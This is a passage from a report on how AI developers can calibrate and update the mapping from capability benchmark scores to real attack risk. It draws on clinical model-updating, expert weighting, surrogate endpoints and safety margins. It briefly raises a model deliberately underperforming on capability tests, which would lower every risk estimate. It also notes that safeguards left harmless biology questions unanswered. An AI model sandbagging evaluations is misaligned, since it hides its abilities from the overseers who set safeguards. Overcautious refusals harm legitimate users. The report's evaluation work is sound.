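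This mistake has little effect on the cut-off, which comes out at 0.75 instead of 0.71. It matters much more for stronger models. At C = 2, attackers' estimated chance of success is 56% under the compromise and 70% under the steeper line. A developer that expects to release such a model soon should pay for the extra attempts, or for a third group that uses a model near C = 2.

The caution can prevent overfitting. In one of Vergouwe and colleagues' three examples in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, a test of the original model against a full revision was statistically significant, but the revised model was overfitted, with a calibration slope of 0.86. The closed procedure instead chose an intercept shift, which did not overfit.

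### Comparisons of updating strategies

The closed procedure did less well when researchers applied it over and over with little data. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, used the records of American lung transplant patients to predict death within a year. They built a model on 2,853 patients from 2007 to 2009, then updated it every quarter from 2010 to 2015 and tested each version on the next quarter's patients. A typical quarter had 456 patients and 60 deaths. These are the results when each update used only the latest quarter:

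| Strategy | Parameters changed per update | Updates | Calibration intercept (ideal 0) | Calibration slope (ideal 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.79 |
| Shift the intercept | 1 | 24 | −0.47 | 0.76 |
| Change intercept and slope | 2 | 24 | −0.45 | 0.77 |
| Closed testing | 7.2 on average | 12 | −1.66 | 0.12 |
| Full re-fit | 15 | 24 | −1.84 | 0.02 |

A slope of 0.02 means that almost none of the differences in risk that the re-fitted models predicted between patients were real. Sixty deaths are far too few to estimate 15 parameters. One parameter is for a large rise in creatinine (a sign of kidney trouble), and in seven of the 24 quarters no patient had such a rise, so the data contained no information about that parameter. Closed testing made half as many updates, but five of its twelve were full re-fits, and these probably caused most of the harm to its predictions.

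More data helped the complicated methods most. When Schnellinger and colleagues used the latest eight quarters of data for each update, the calibration slope for full re-fitting rose from 0.02 to 0.76, still below the 0.92 reached by simply adjusting the intercept and slope. Waiting longer between updates did not bring the same benefit as keeping old data. With one update every eight quarters, the calibration intercept of the simplest method worsened from −0.47 to −0.60.

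Updating can also do harm when nothing has changed. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, the published version of Tanner and colleagues' study, includes a simulation with a constant event rate. All the updated models were less well calibrated than the one the researchers left unchanged, because each update added random error and there was no drift to correct. A developer should therefore want evidence of drift before re-fitting, rather than re-fit just because an update is scheduled.

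Simple methods fail when conditions change in a way they can't represent. In Tanner and colleagues' covid-19 study, the intercept shift badly underestimated deaths in the winter of 2020, with an error of 3.16 in the calibration intercept. Full re-fitting and a Bayesian method, which the next part describes, had errors of only −0.04 and −0.01. They probably followed the winter wave because they included current regional infection rates as a predictor, which an intercept shift can't add. But in the following period both methods did worse than the untouched model, with errors of about −1.1 compared with −0.49.

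No strategy was best in every case. For a developer with a few hundred staged attempts, the transplant results strongly support changing one or two parameters at a time. The covid results are a reason to record anything that comes in waves, such as the number of active criminal gangs, so that a temporary wave doesn't distort the intercept.

### Shrinkage and old data

Even if the developer adjusts only one parameter, chance can make the adjustment too large. Shrinkage reduces the estimated change more when the estimate is more uncertain. The developer needs two numbers to do this and should set the first before seeing any results.

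The first is the size of change that it considers plausible. Suppose that it judged, before the exercise, that attackers' log-odds might typically move by about 0.5 in either direction between checks. This is the prior standard deviation. The second is the sampling error of the estimated shift. For 52 successes in 100 attempts it is

1 / √(100 × 0.52 × 0.48) = 0.20

The share of the observed shift that the developer keeps is the prior variance divided by the sum of the two variances:

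0.5² / (0.5² + 0.20²) = 0.25 / 0.29 = 0.86

In the case where the control group rose to 37%, the shift is therefore 0.86 × 0.58 = 0.50 instead of 0.58. The new mapping is

log-odds of success = −0.60 + 0.5C

and the cut-off is (−0.405 + 0.60) / 0.5 = 0.39. The developer estimated the shift from the attempts with AI alone, so the control group offers a partial check. The new mapping predicts 35 successes without AI, close to the 37 observed.

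If the attempts came from a few teams whose results were correlated, as in the earlier example, the sampling variance would double. The shift would then shrink to 0.44, and the cut-off would be 0.51.

Shrinkage can make the cut-off less cautious. Here it raises the cut-off from 0.23 to 0.39, so models that score between those values are exempt from the stronger safeguards only because the developer gave some weight to its old mapping. A company that wanted a high cut-off could claim to have been very confident in that mapping. If it claimed a prior standard deviation of 0.1, it would keep only a fifth of the observed shift and put the cut-off at 1.16.

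Bayesian updating repeats this calculation, starting each time from the previous result. In its simplest form, old data always count as much as new data, so the mapping becomes slower to change each year. Tanner and colleagues avoided this with a forgetting factor. Before each update, they divided the standard error of every earlier estimate by 0.9, so the old evidence kept 81% of its weight. After three updates, it has about half its original weight. If every batch is equally informative, the estimate never reflects more than about five batches' worth of data.

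A factor of 0.9 may be far too high for cybercrime. After the developer's update, the standard error for the intercept is 0.19, and dividing by 0.9 raises it only to 0.21. If the developer still believes attackers could shift by 0.5 before the next check, it needs a factor of about 0.35. Tanner and colleagues found that their results hardly depended on the factor between 0.9 and 0.99, but they did not face opponents trying to defeat the model.

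The starting values also have to match the method. The first Bayesian update in the covid study reduced the C-index, which measures how well a model ranks people, from 0.92 to 0.76. The researchers had taken their starting values from a model that made different assumptions about how risk varies over time. A developer could make the same mistake by using a slope from one benchmark scale on another without linking the two scales.

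Feng and colleagues distinguish two ways a procedure can do badly. It can over-update and predict worse than the original model would have, or it can under-update and do worse than the best series of changes an analyst could have chosen with hindsight. They tested two Bayesian methods, one that assumes a single lasting correction and one that lets the correction drift. On the lung disease records described earlier, an index of calibration error, where zero is perfect, fell from 1.53 with no updates to 0.69 with the single correction and 0.45 with the drifting one.

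They also proved a limit on how much damage over-updating can do. For the method with a single correction, the limit grows in proportion to

(d / T) × ln(1 + T / d)

where d is the number of parameters and T the number of observations. With 100 observations, the value for 15 parameters is about four times the value for two. The guarantee covers only the average over the whole period. The updated model can still do worse than the original for a while, which is a serious limitation if a dangerous model comes out at that moment.

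### Asking the experts again

The 100 staged attempts contain no information about models at C = 3, and the developer may have no such model to test. If attackers have changed their methods, the experts' original answers about strong models may also be out of date, and the developer then has to ask its panel of experts again.

The developer should ask the same experts the same questions where it can, and collect their first answers before showing them the new results. Otherwise the evidence may count twice. If the experts have already raised their estimates because of the 52 successes, and the developer uses those estimates as the prior for a re-fit on the same 52 successes, it will move the mapping too far.

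A second round could also give more weight to the more reliable experts. Murray and colleagues weight every expert equally, but Cooke's Classical Model weights experts by how well they answer an initial set of seed questions. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, which applies the method to food poisoning, describes the ideal seed question as one whose answer nobody knows at the time but everyone will know later.

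For each seed question, an expert gives three values, such as a low one with a 5% chance of being above the truth, a middle one, and a high one with a 5% chance of being below it. The organisers then score the expert on statistical accuracy, which is a p-value for the hypothesis that the expert's probabilities are right, and informativeness, which measures how narrow the ranges are. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* explains that experts whose statistical accuracy is below a certain level get no weight. The organisers choose the level that makes the panel as a whole perform best.

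Accuracy affects an expert's weight much more than informativeness does. Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. Nine of the true values fall inside the first expert's ranges and one falls above. For the second expert, three fall below, four inside and three above. Their accuracy scores are about 0.68 and 0.002. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* calls a factor of two in informativeness a very noticeable difference, but even if the second expert were twice as informative, the first would get nearly 200 times the weight.

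Performance weights could therefore move the developer's cut-off a long way. The five experts originally estimated success rates of 35%, 40%, 48%, 55% and 60% at C = 2. Suppose only the experts who answered 55% and 48% pass the seed questions, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 respectively. The full method combines the experts' whole ranges, but for illustration we can take a weighted average of their best guesses in log-odds. This average gives a slope of 0.61 and would have put the cut-off in the original mapping at 1.14 instead of 1.39. If only the most sceptical expert had passed, the cut-off would have been 2.89.

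The evidence for the method comes from other fields. *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, which concerns forecasts of sea-level rise, describes a comparison across 62 expert studies. For each study, the researchers calculated performance weights from some of the seed questions, then tested them against equal weights on the rest. The commentary's writers, who had used Cooke's method themselves, treat the results as clear support for it.

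It is uncertain whether that would carry over to AI risk. The developer could easily find seed questions about staged break-ins, such as how many of the next 100 will succeed, because it already runs the exercises that would answer them. But an expert who predicts those well may have no special knowledge of rare attacks on power systems. With only five people on the panel, performance weights may also let just one or two experts determine the result. A sensible compromise is to calculate the cut-off twice, once with performance weights and once with equal weights, and to treat a large gap between the two results as a reason to recruit more experts.

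### Adding a missing route

A mapping of criminal attacks can't account for the Hugging Face breach, whatever its intercept and slope, because no criminal took part. The evidence for rebuilding the mapping therefore differs from the evidence for re-fitting it. One well-documented incident can show that a route exists, but not how often anyone or anything will take it. The developer should add the route with a wide range for its probability and leave the old parameters unchanged, unless the incident also provides evidence about them.

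SaferAI's scenarios already favour familiar crimes. If the developer rebuilt the mapping by adding a scenario after each incident, the mapping would grow but keep that bias. The developer should also look for routes to harm that nobody has used yet, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars.

Some missing factors affect every scenario at once. If poor capability elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, or the model deliberately does badly on the tests, the estimate for every attack step will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other parameter if they included it explicitly. A developer that finds its estimates too low for every step should therefore check the test procedure before re-fitting each step separately.

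### When safeguards hide the danger

All these methods assume that the outcomes reflect what the AI model can do. That assumption fails when the developer has already acted on the mapping.

As with the critical care patients described earlier, a re-fit that ignores what doctors did makes the warning signs look less serious than they are. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, study what happens when analysts repeatedly re-fit a model this way. For example, if a risk score leads doctors to take patients off a dangerous drug, the next score will underestimate the drug's danger, and doctors who rely on that score will have less reason to withdraw the drug.

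The developer can fall into the same trap. Its re-fitted mapping, −0.60 + 0.5C, gives attackers a 60% chance of success with a model at C = 2. That is far above the 40% limit, so the developer adds safeguards, and only one gang in ten gets round them. The other nine succeed 35% of the time without AI. The average success rate is

0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 35% ≈ 38%

A year later, an analyst re-fits the slope to this figure without accounting for the safeguards. The slope falls from 0.5 to about 0.05, and the cut-off rises from 0.39 to about 3.7. The developer concludes that capable models are safe and releases the next model at C = 2 without safeguards. Attackers succeed 60% of the time again, the next re-fit returns the slope to its old value, and the developer reinstates the safeguards.

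Liley and colleagues show mathematically when this kind of alternation occurs. As a simplified example, suppose the risk without any intervention is 60%, and each percentage point of estimated risk prompts safeguards that remove half a point of real risk. The first estimate is 60%, so safeguards reduce the real risk to 30%. The next estimate is 30%, so the safeguards are weaker and the real risk rises to 45%. Later values approach 40%. If each point of estimated risk instead removes a full point of real risk, the estimate swings between 60% and zero forever. In general, the estimates do not settle if a small rise in estimated risk causes an equal or larger fall in real risk. The proof assumes that interventions strengthen gradually. A capability threshold brings in all the safeguards at once, which makes swings more likely.

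Even when the estimates settle, they can mislead. In the example where the estimate approaches 40%, that figure correctly describes the risk with safeguards in place, but anyone who reads it as the risk from the AI model itself will underestimate the danger of removing the safeguards. Liley and colleagues also show that a better statistical method can appear to perform worse once interventions have begun, so an organisation may mistakenly reject the better method.

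### Keeping the safeguards out of the estimate

The cheapest remedy is to record the safeguards as a variable. If the developer knows what share of gangs gets round them, which we can call q, it can write

observed rate = q × rate with the model + (1 − q) × rate without it

and solve for the rate with the model. In the example this gives 60% again. But with q at one in ten, every error in the observed rate becomes ten times larger. After 1,000 real attacks, the standard error of the observed rate is about 1.5 percentage points, so the standard error of the answer is about 15 points. The answer also depends heavily on q. If the developer thought that one gang in five got round the safeguards, it would infer a success rate of 48%.

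The developer can learn much more by testing without the safeguards, on isolated networks with people it trusts. If 60 of 100 staged attempts succeed, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. Matching that would take nearly 10,000 real attacks behind the safeguards, even if the developer knew q exactly. But volunteers may not behave like criminals, so the developer should still compare the staged results with those from real attacks.

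The ability score needs the same separation. Sperrin and colleagues accounted for blood pressure drugs by giving the risk model each patient's blood pressure from before treatment and then applying the drug's benefit once. The developer should likewise measure C with the safeguards off and apply their effect separately. If the model refuses half of the benchmark tasks with the safeguards on, its score will already be lower, and multiplying by q would count the refusals twice.

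Liley and colleagues also suggest a hold-out group, a random set of patients for whom nobody calculates the score. Their outcomes show what happens without the interventions that the score prompts, but these patients lose any benefit from it. An AI developer would have to do the equivalent by removing the safeguards for a random set of customers, which would be indefensible for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

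A staged exercise can include the comparison without exposing the public. The developer could randomly assign its volunteers to work without AI, with the safeguarded model or with the same model without safeguards. If the mapping is right, about 35%, 38% and 60% of attempts at C = 2 should succeed, respectively. Only the difference between the no-AI and unsafeguarded results should be used to estimate the slope. The result for the safeguarded model measures how well the safeguards work, and the developer should measure it again whenever the safeguards change or attackers find a new way around them.

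## Deciding how reliable the mapping must be

No re-fit will make the mapping exactly right, so the hypothetical developer has to decide how much error it can accept. When it released its model with a score of 1.2, it checked only that the score was below the cut-off of 1.39, even though it thought attackers' log-odds of success could easily be 0.5 higher or lower than the mapping predicted. The predicted log-odds were −0.50, only 0.095 below the limit. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, there was a 42% chance that the model was already over the limit, and the staged break-ins later indicated that it was.

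### The cost of each mistake

The developer can make two mistakes. A needless trigger puts safeguards on a model that is below the threshold, which costs money and frustrates honest customers. A missed crossing leaves them off a model that is above it. If p is the probability that the model is above the threshold, F the cost of a needless trigger and M the cost of a missed crossing, the average costs are

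cost of adding safeguards = (1 − p) × F

cost of leaving them off = p × M

Adding safeguards is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed crossing is nine times as costly as a needless trigger, the developer should act once p exceeds 10%. Suppose a missed crossing costs $180 million and a needless trigger costs $20 million. For the model that scored 1.2, the expected cost would be about $12 million with safeguards and $76 million without them. M, the cost of a missed crossing, should include only the harm that safeguards would have prevented, since attackers would do some damage even with safeguards in place.

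Doctors use the same rule, and often work backwards from a patient's choice to infer how he weighs the two mistakes. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives an example of acting at 5%, which means treating a miss as 19 times as bad. An auditor can infer a developer's weighting in the same way. A company that adds safeguards only when a model is more likely than not to be over the threshold is treating the two mistakes as equally bad, even if its policy implies otherwise.

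The developer pays for a needless trigger, but most of the harm from a missed crossing falls on the public. If the developer counted only its own losses, M might be smaller than F, and it would then wait until p was above 50%. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes a similar disagreement about which companies should face audits, since some people worry more about unnecessary audits and others about dangerous companies escaping scrutiny. Koessler and colleagues list three value judgements behind any risk threshold: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to deal with uncertainty. Test data can't settle these, so the company's board or a regulator should set the ratio of M to F, rather than the analysts who fit the mapping.

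The harm from errors also determines whether a mapping is good enough to use. Suppose later evidence shows that 6 of 20 models were above the threshold. The last two columns below measure that harm in units of one needless trigger.

| Policy | Missed crossings | Needless triggers | Cost if a miss is nine times as bad | Cost if both are equally bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping A | 1 | 2 | 11 | 3 |
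| Mapping B | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Always add safeguards | 0 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Never add safeguards | 6 | 0 | 54 | 6 |

Mapping B makes more mistakes than mapping A but is the better choice when misses are much worse than false alarms. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* explains that good ranking and calibration do not establish that a model is useful for decisions, and that analysts should also compare it with default strategies. If misses are nine times as bad as false alarms, a mapping whose weighted errors total more than 14 would be worse than applying safeguards to everything without a mapping.

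### Turning the rule into a safety margin

The developer now needs the score at which p reaches 10%. In a normal distribution, the top 10% of values start 1.28 standard deviations above the average. The trigger point therefore has to be 1.28 standard deviations below the limit in log-odds, and dividing by the slope converts this distance into a score:

safety margin = 1.28 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.28

The first 0.5 is the uncertainty in the log-odds and the second is the slope. The 100 staged attempts cut the uncertainty to 0.19 (0.186 before rounding), which reduces the margin to 0.48. A different cost ratio would change the margin.

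| Cost of a miss compared with a needless trigger | Act when p exceeds | Margin before the trial | Margin after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 times | 20% | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| 9 times | 10% | 1.28 | 0.48 |
| 19 times | 5% | 1.64 | 0.61 |
| 99 times | 1% | 2.33 | 0.86 |

Better data affect the margin more than moderate disagreements about how bad a miss is. After the trial, a board member who thinks a miss is 99 times as bad would accept a smaller margin than a colleague who thinks it is nine times as bad would have accepted before the trial. The bottom row is the least trustworthy because it depends on the extreme end of the distribution, where an overlooked route to harm or another surprise matters most.

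The trigger point can fall even when the margin shrinks. Before the trial, the developer should have added safeguards at C = 1.39 − 1.28 = 0.11. The trial reduced the margin to 0.48 but also lowered the cut-off to 0.39, so the new trigger point is 0.39 − 0.48 = −0.09. A model that gives attackers no help has C = 0, which is above this trigger point, so the developer would have to put safeguards on every model. This happens because unaided attackers already succeed in about 35% of attempts, and there is a 15% chance that their true success rate is above the 40% limit.

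If a model is useless to attackers, failing to apply safeguards does no harm, so the rule should not apply. The developer could avoid this problem if its board switched to the uplift limit of 15 percentage points. The cut-off would then be about 1.23, and the main uncertainty would be in the slope. With 100 attempts in each group, there is about a 10% chance that the true slope is above 0.81. At that slope, attackers gain 15 points from a model that scores 0.76, so safeguards should start at that score.

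Error in a new model's score widens the margin further. If the model solves half of the 100 tasks, the standard error of its estimated ability is about 0.2, and the margin after the trial grows from 0.48 to 0.54. If the model solves 95 tasks, which is close to saturating the test, the margin grows to 0.76.

Some errors go mostly in one direction, and the developer should subtract them from the trigger point. If better tools usually add 0.3 to a model's score in the year after its release, the trigger point should be 0.3 lower, on top of the margin for chance errors. Ziosi and colleagues report that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin to cover such later improvements, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that people get round. They find that developers often leave such margins out.

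### Margins and the pace of new models

Whether a margin of 1.28 is large depends on how fast models improve. The three models that the developer used to link its tests scored 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. If each new release gains about 0.5, a margin of 1.28 covers two or three releases and a margin of 0.48 covers about one. If the cut-off stays the same, the trial could therefore spare the developer needless safeguards on one or two models, and the $20 million saved on each would pay for many staged break-ins.

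Safeguards also take time to build. Suppose a new model comes out every six months and safeguards take four months to build and test. The developer has enough time if it starts work as soon as a model comes within 0.5 of the trigger point, because the next model will probably pass it. If safeguards take nine months, the developer has to start one release earlier, when a model is within 1.0. With the wider margin of 1.28, work would then begin 2.28 below the cut-off, more than two years before a model is likely to reach it. A developer that can't plan that far ahead has to reduce the uncertainty, build safeguards faster or be ready to delay a release.

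### Medicine's test for stand-in measurements

A safety margin allows for errors of roughly known size, but it gives little protection if a change in the score doesn't bring the expected change in harm. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they measure surrogate endpoints, such as blood pressure or tumour growth, in place of outcomes such as survival.

Surrogates have misled doctors badly. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* cites a trial in which drugs given after a heart attack greatly reduced irregular heartbeats but increased sudden deaths. Fluoride treatment made bones denser, yet fractures became more common. A surrogate can be associated with an outcome and still fail to predict it once someone deliberately changes the surrogate. An AI developer could make the same mistake by training its model to do badly on hacking puzzles. The model's score would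 fall, but it would be nearly as useful to attackers if it could still write working malware.

*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement* describes three levels of evidence for surrogates that agencies commonly use when they assess new treatments. The weakest is a plausible biological reason for the surrogate to work. The next is evidence that patients with better surrogate measurements also have better outcomes. The strongest comes from many randomised trials in which treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on the outcome. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* contrasts two measurements used in heart research. In one protocol, the evidence for pulse wave speed was only a correlation with heart disease, whereas in another, the evidence for systolic blood pressure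 was a combined analysis of randomised trials.

In the strongest test of a surrogate, researchers plot each trial as a point, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on the outcome on the other, and measure how closely the points follow a line. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* reports that Germany's health technology institute, IQWiG, considers a surrogate highly reliable if the 95% range for the correlation lies entirely at or above 0.85, and invalid if it lies entirely at or below 0.70. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* calls these cut-offs arbitrary, but they at least allow a surrogate to fail. Researchers should also validate a surrogate separately for each class of drug and stage of treatment. For AI, this would mean separate tests for ransomware and espionage, and for novices and skilled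 attackers.

AI mappings are a long way from passing. Experts can give plausible reasons for linking hacking benchmarks to real attacks, and models that do better on puzzles also tend to get further in AISI's simulated networks, though these are only stand-ins for real networks. The strongest level of evidence would be a correlation across randomised trials, with each trial comparing two models, or a model with none, and supplying one point. The Active Site trial supplies one point for laboratory work and AISI's trial with 157 people supplies one for hacking, but a single point in each field can't establish a correlation.

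Even a very good mapping would need many trials to meet the German standard. If the observed correlation were 0.95, it would take about 15 trials to bring the lower end of the range up to 0.85. If it were 0.90, it would take about 86. At Righetti's proposed rate of two laboratory trials a year, 15 trials would take more than seven years and, at $1.9 million each, cost about $28 million. These figures ignore chance errors within each trial, so the number of trials needed is higher. Staged break-ins are more practical, since 15 comparisons with 100 attempts in each group would take 3,000 attempts.

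Even a high correlation doesn't show how much a score must rise before the developer can conclude that attackers will do better. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest change in a surrogate, here the benchmark score, that reliably predicts some change in the outcome. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* presents it as an answer to the problem that no particular correlation below 1 is clearly good enough. Suppose the developer's predictions of the difference between two models are typically wrong by 0.3 in log-odds. With a slope of 0.5, a new model would have to score about 1.2 more than the old one before the developer could conclude, at the usual 95% level, that attackers do better with it. If scores rise by 0.5 per release, that takes three releases.

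Medical regulators don't always wait for such evidence. According to *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals*, 67% of American cancer drug approvals between 2008 and 2012 relied on a surrogate. After about four and a half years on the market, 86% of those approvals had an unknown effect on survival or no demonstrated gain. Some of the drugs with unknown effects may still improve survival, but the figures suggest that the missing evidence often doesn't arrive by itself once a product is on sale.

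Developers should not have to meet this strict standard before adding safeguards, because harm could occur long before anyone had run 15 trials. The standard is more appropriate when a developer wants to use a low score as its main reason for leaving safeguards off.

### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

Older industries do use numerical limits to make decisions, but they have better evidence for checking whether they meet them. Murray and colleagues calculate that the American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours is equivalent to one in 114,155 aircraft-years. No manufacturer could verify this by flying, because even with no failures it would need about three billion flight-hours to be 95% confident that the rate was below the limit.

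Engineers instead estimate how often individual parts fail and calculate how failures could combine. The two main methods in nuclear power, according to Ziosi and colleagues, are working back from an accident to its possible causes and working forward from a fault to its possible consequences. If each of two pumps fails once in 1,000 uses and the failures are independent, both will fail once in a million uses. If one failure in 50 disables both pumps, for example because they share a power supply, both will fail about once in 50,000 uses. The calculation is therefore only as good as the evidence about shared causes. But pumps fail often enough for engineers to count the failures, and pumps, unlike attackers, don't adapt to defeat a safety system.

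The British nuclear regulator has a lower limit of one in a million, below which a risk of death is broadly acceptable, as well as its upper limit of one in 10,000 per plant-year. Between the two, the usual principle is to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A developer could copy this arrangement, with light safeguards in a middle band of scores and full ones above it. But the two nuclear limits differ by a factor of 100, while the outbreak risks given by the middle half of forecasters in Parry and colleagues' first survey spanned a factor of 200. Two fairly typical forecasters could therefore put the same risk on opposite sides of a band as wide as the British one.

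AI law has so far set numbers mainly for severity. Anterola and colleagues note that laws in California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definitions don't include an acceptable yearly probability for such an event. In American aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency, so manufacturers can't each choose their own.

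### Whether to use numbers at all

SaferAI's researchers defend the use of imperfect estimates by pointing to the history of nuclear safety. American regulators once argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst reactor accident. In 1966 experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers, so regulators had to argue that such an accident was improbable. The first systematic study of the probabilities appeared in 1975 and drew heavy criticism, and the regulator withdrew part of its support in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor faults contributed most to the risk, and the Three Mile Island accident that same year developed from such faults.

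This history is better evidence that a detailed model can find weak points than that its total is accurate. SaferAI likewise warns against basing decisions directly on its cyber estimates until someone has validated them further. The hypothetical developer can follow this advice and still use its mapping, for example to choose the next experiment. But it still has to decide whether to release a model, and if it refuses to state a probability, that decision will imply one that nobody can check.

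The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposing case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: with data on similar past events, with a reliable theory, or with personal judgement backed by a good record. There are no similar past events and no reliable theory for human extinction caused by AI, and judgements about it vary enormously. In a 2022 tournament, the 75th percentile estimate of the risk by 2100 among AI experts was 12%, at least 100 times the 25th percentile estimate among superforecasters.

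A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. The two differ on only about one question in a hundred, and then only slightly. Showing reliably which is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method and about a trillion under another, so a forecaster could exaggerate rare risks by a factor of 10,000 without anyone noticing. Under the first method, a forecaster who gives a rare event a probability of zero gets an infinite penalty if it happens, so people who are unsure have a reason to guess high.

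Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is narrower than their title might suggest. It concerns extinction and public policy, and they accept that forecasts may be useful to companies. It has little force against a mapping for ransomware attacks on small businesses, where 100 staged attempts were enough to expose an error of 14 percentage points. It applies much more to the last step of a biological mapping, from a novice's success in a laboratory to an epidemic. The policy concern also applies if a government uses a company's mapping to restrict what other people may release. They say a state must be able to explain such restrictions to the people who bear the burden of them, which seems right, and "the experts' median was 1.5%" is a poor explanation.

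In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes expressing uncertainty with two numbers instead of a single probability. His example is a die with three hidden sides and three visible ones, one of which has a star. Only one side certainly has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star with a strength of 1/6, which he calls Belief. Up to four sides could have one, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between the two numbers measures ignorance. A guess based on the visible sides alone would give a probability of 1/3, which hides how little anyone knows about the other three.

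In the developer's case, suppose an expert is 20% certain that a new model is over the threshold and 80% certain that it isn't, but the analyst considers the expert only 30% reliable. In Lohn's method, the analyst multiplies both figures by 0.3 and treats the remaining 70% as ignorance. Belief that the model is over the threshold falls to 6%, and Plausibility rises to 76%. The developer's rule is to act above 10%, so it would leave the safeguards off if it used Belief and add them if it used Plausibility. The calculation distinguishes weak evidence of danger from good evidence of safety, but the developer still has to choose how to treat ignorance. The 30% for reliability is also a guess, so some of the false precision is now in that figure.

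Lohn accepts that probabilities are often suitable for hacking, because intrusions are common enough for statistics. The developer can probably best use his method to report how much of an estimate comes from ignorance, particularly in biology. Anterola and colleagues make a similar distinction. They calculate expected harm for cyberattacks, using illustrative values they chose themselves, but decline to give a numerical threshold for biology because the evidence is too thin.

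### Treating a model as over the threshold

When tests can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold, developers often assume that it has. OpenAI did this in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it launched with the safeguards for its "High" level in hacking, and called the classification a precaution. Anthropic had done much the same in biology with Claude Opus 4. This approach requires a threshold. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic's safety policy has had no cyber threshold since February 2026, so the company has no formal level at which to place a model whose hacking ability is uncertain.

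"We cannot rule it out" could mean a probability of 3% or 60%, and the default makes more sense at 60%. Suppose the developer treats 20 models as over the threshold and, as before, a needless trigger costs $20 million and a miss costs $180 million. If each model has a 20% chance of being over the threshold, the developer should expect 16 needless triggers, which cost $320 million, and four prevented misses, which save $720 million. The precaution saves $400 million overall, even though most of the triggers are needless. If the chance is only 5%, the developer should expect 19 needless triggers, which cost $380 million, and one prevented miss, which saves $180 million, for an overall loss of $200 million.

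Precautions can considerably hinder honest users. The Anthropic model in SecureBio's tests at first left most harmless biology questions unanswered. In hacking, defenders looking for flaws in their own systems may lose access. Precautions can also cause delays and lose customers, but companies rarely publish figures for these, so outsiders can't easily tell what ratio of costs a precaution implies.

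The default also has a less obvious drawback: it gives the company less reason to find out what the model can do. Once the safeguards are on, a trial might only show that the company has been spending money on them needlessly, and real attacks no longer show what the model can do without them. The classification also stops distinguishing between models if every new one gets it automatically.

The hypothetical developer can avoid some of this by giving each precautionary classification an end date and a test. It could treat its next model as over the limit for six months and, during that time, pay for 100 staged attempts with the safeguards off. If 33 or fewer succeed, the chance that the true success rate is above 40%, given the trial results, is less than 10%, and the developer can remove the safeguards. Otherwise, it keeps them.

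## Controlling who changes the mapping, when and why

The staged break-ins left the hypothetical developer with a trigger point of −0.09, so it has to put safeguards on every model. If its board replaces the limit on attackers' total success rate with a limit on uplift, the trigger point rises to 0.76, and the company can sell a small, cheap model that scores 0.5 without safeguards. There are respectable arguments for the switch, but nobody has learned anything new about attackers, and the company wants to sell the model. A mapping has to be updated to stay accurate, but a developer that can change it at will can loosen it whenever a model scores above the trigger point.

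*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests, and the final framework, released in August, no longer contained them. The order of events doesn't establish a motive, and xAI may have had good reasons to drop the thresholds. But without a published explanation, outsiders can't tell whether xAI was correcting a mistake or weakening its commitments.

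A developer can also loosen its mapping by accident. Suppose it pays for a new trial of 100 attempts each time a model crosses the cut-off, and adopts the new cut-off only if it is higher. Each estimate of the cut-off has a standard error of about 0.4. After three new trials, the developer is using the highest of four estimates, which on average is 0.41 above the true value, nearly as much as models gain from one release to the next. This happens even if every trial is honest and attackers stay the same, because the developer looks for mistakes only when it dislikes the result.

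### Scheduled reviews and early ones

Fixed review dates help because the developer then checks its mapping whether or not a model has run into problems. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal duties. In it, the company promises to assess the framework at least once every 12 months. A yearly assessment is slow for hacking, because AISI's estimate of early 2026 implied that models' time horizons grow nearly sixfold in a year. The hypothetical developer reviews its mapping every six months, as often as it releases a model.

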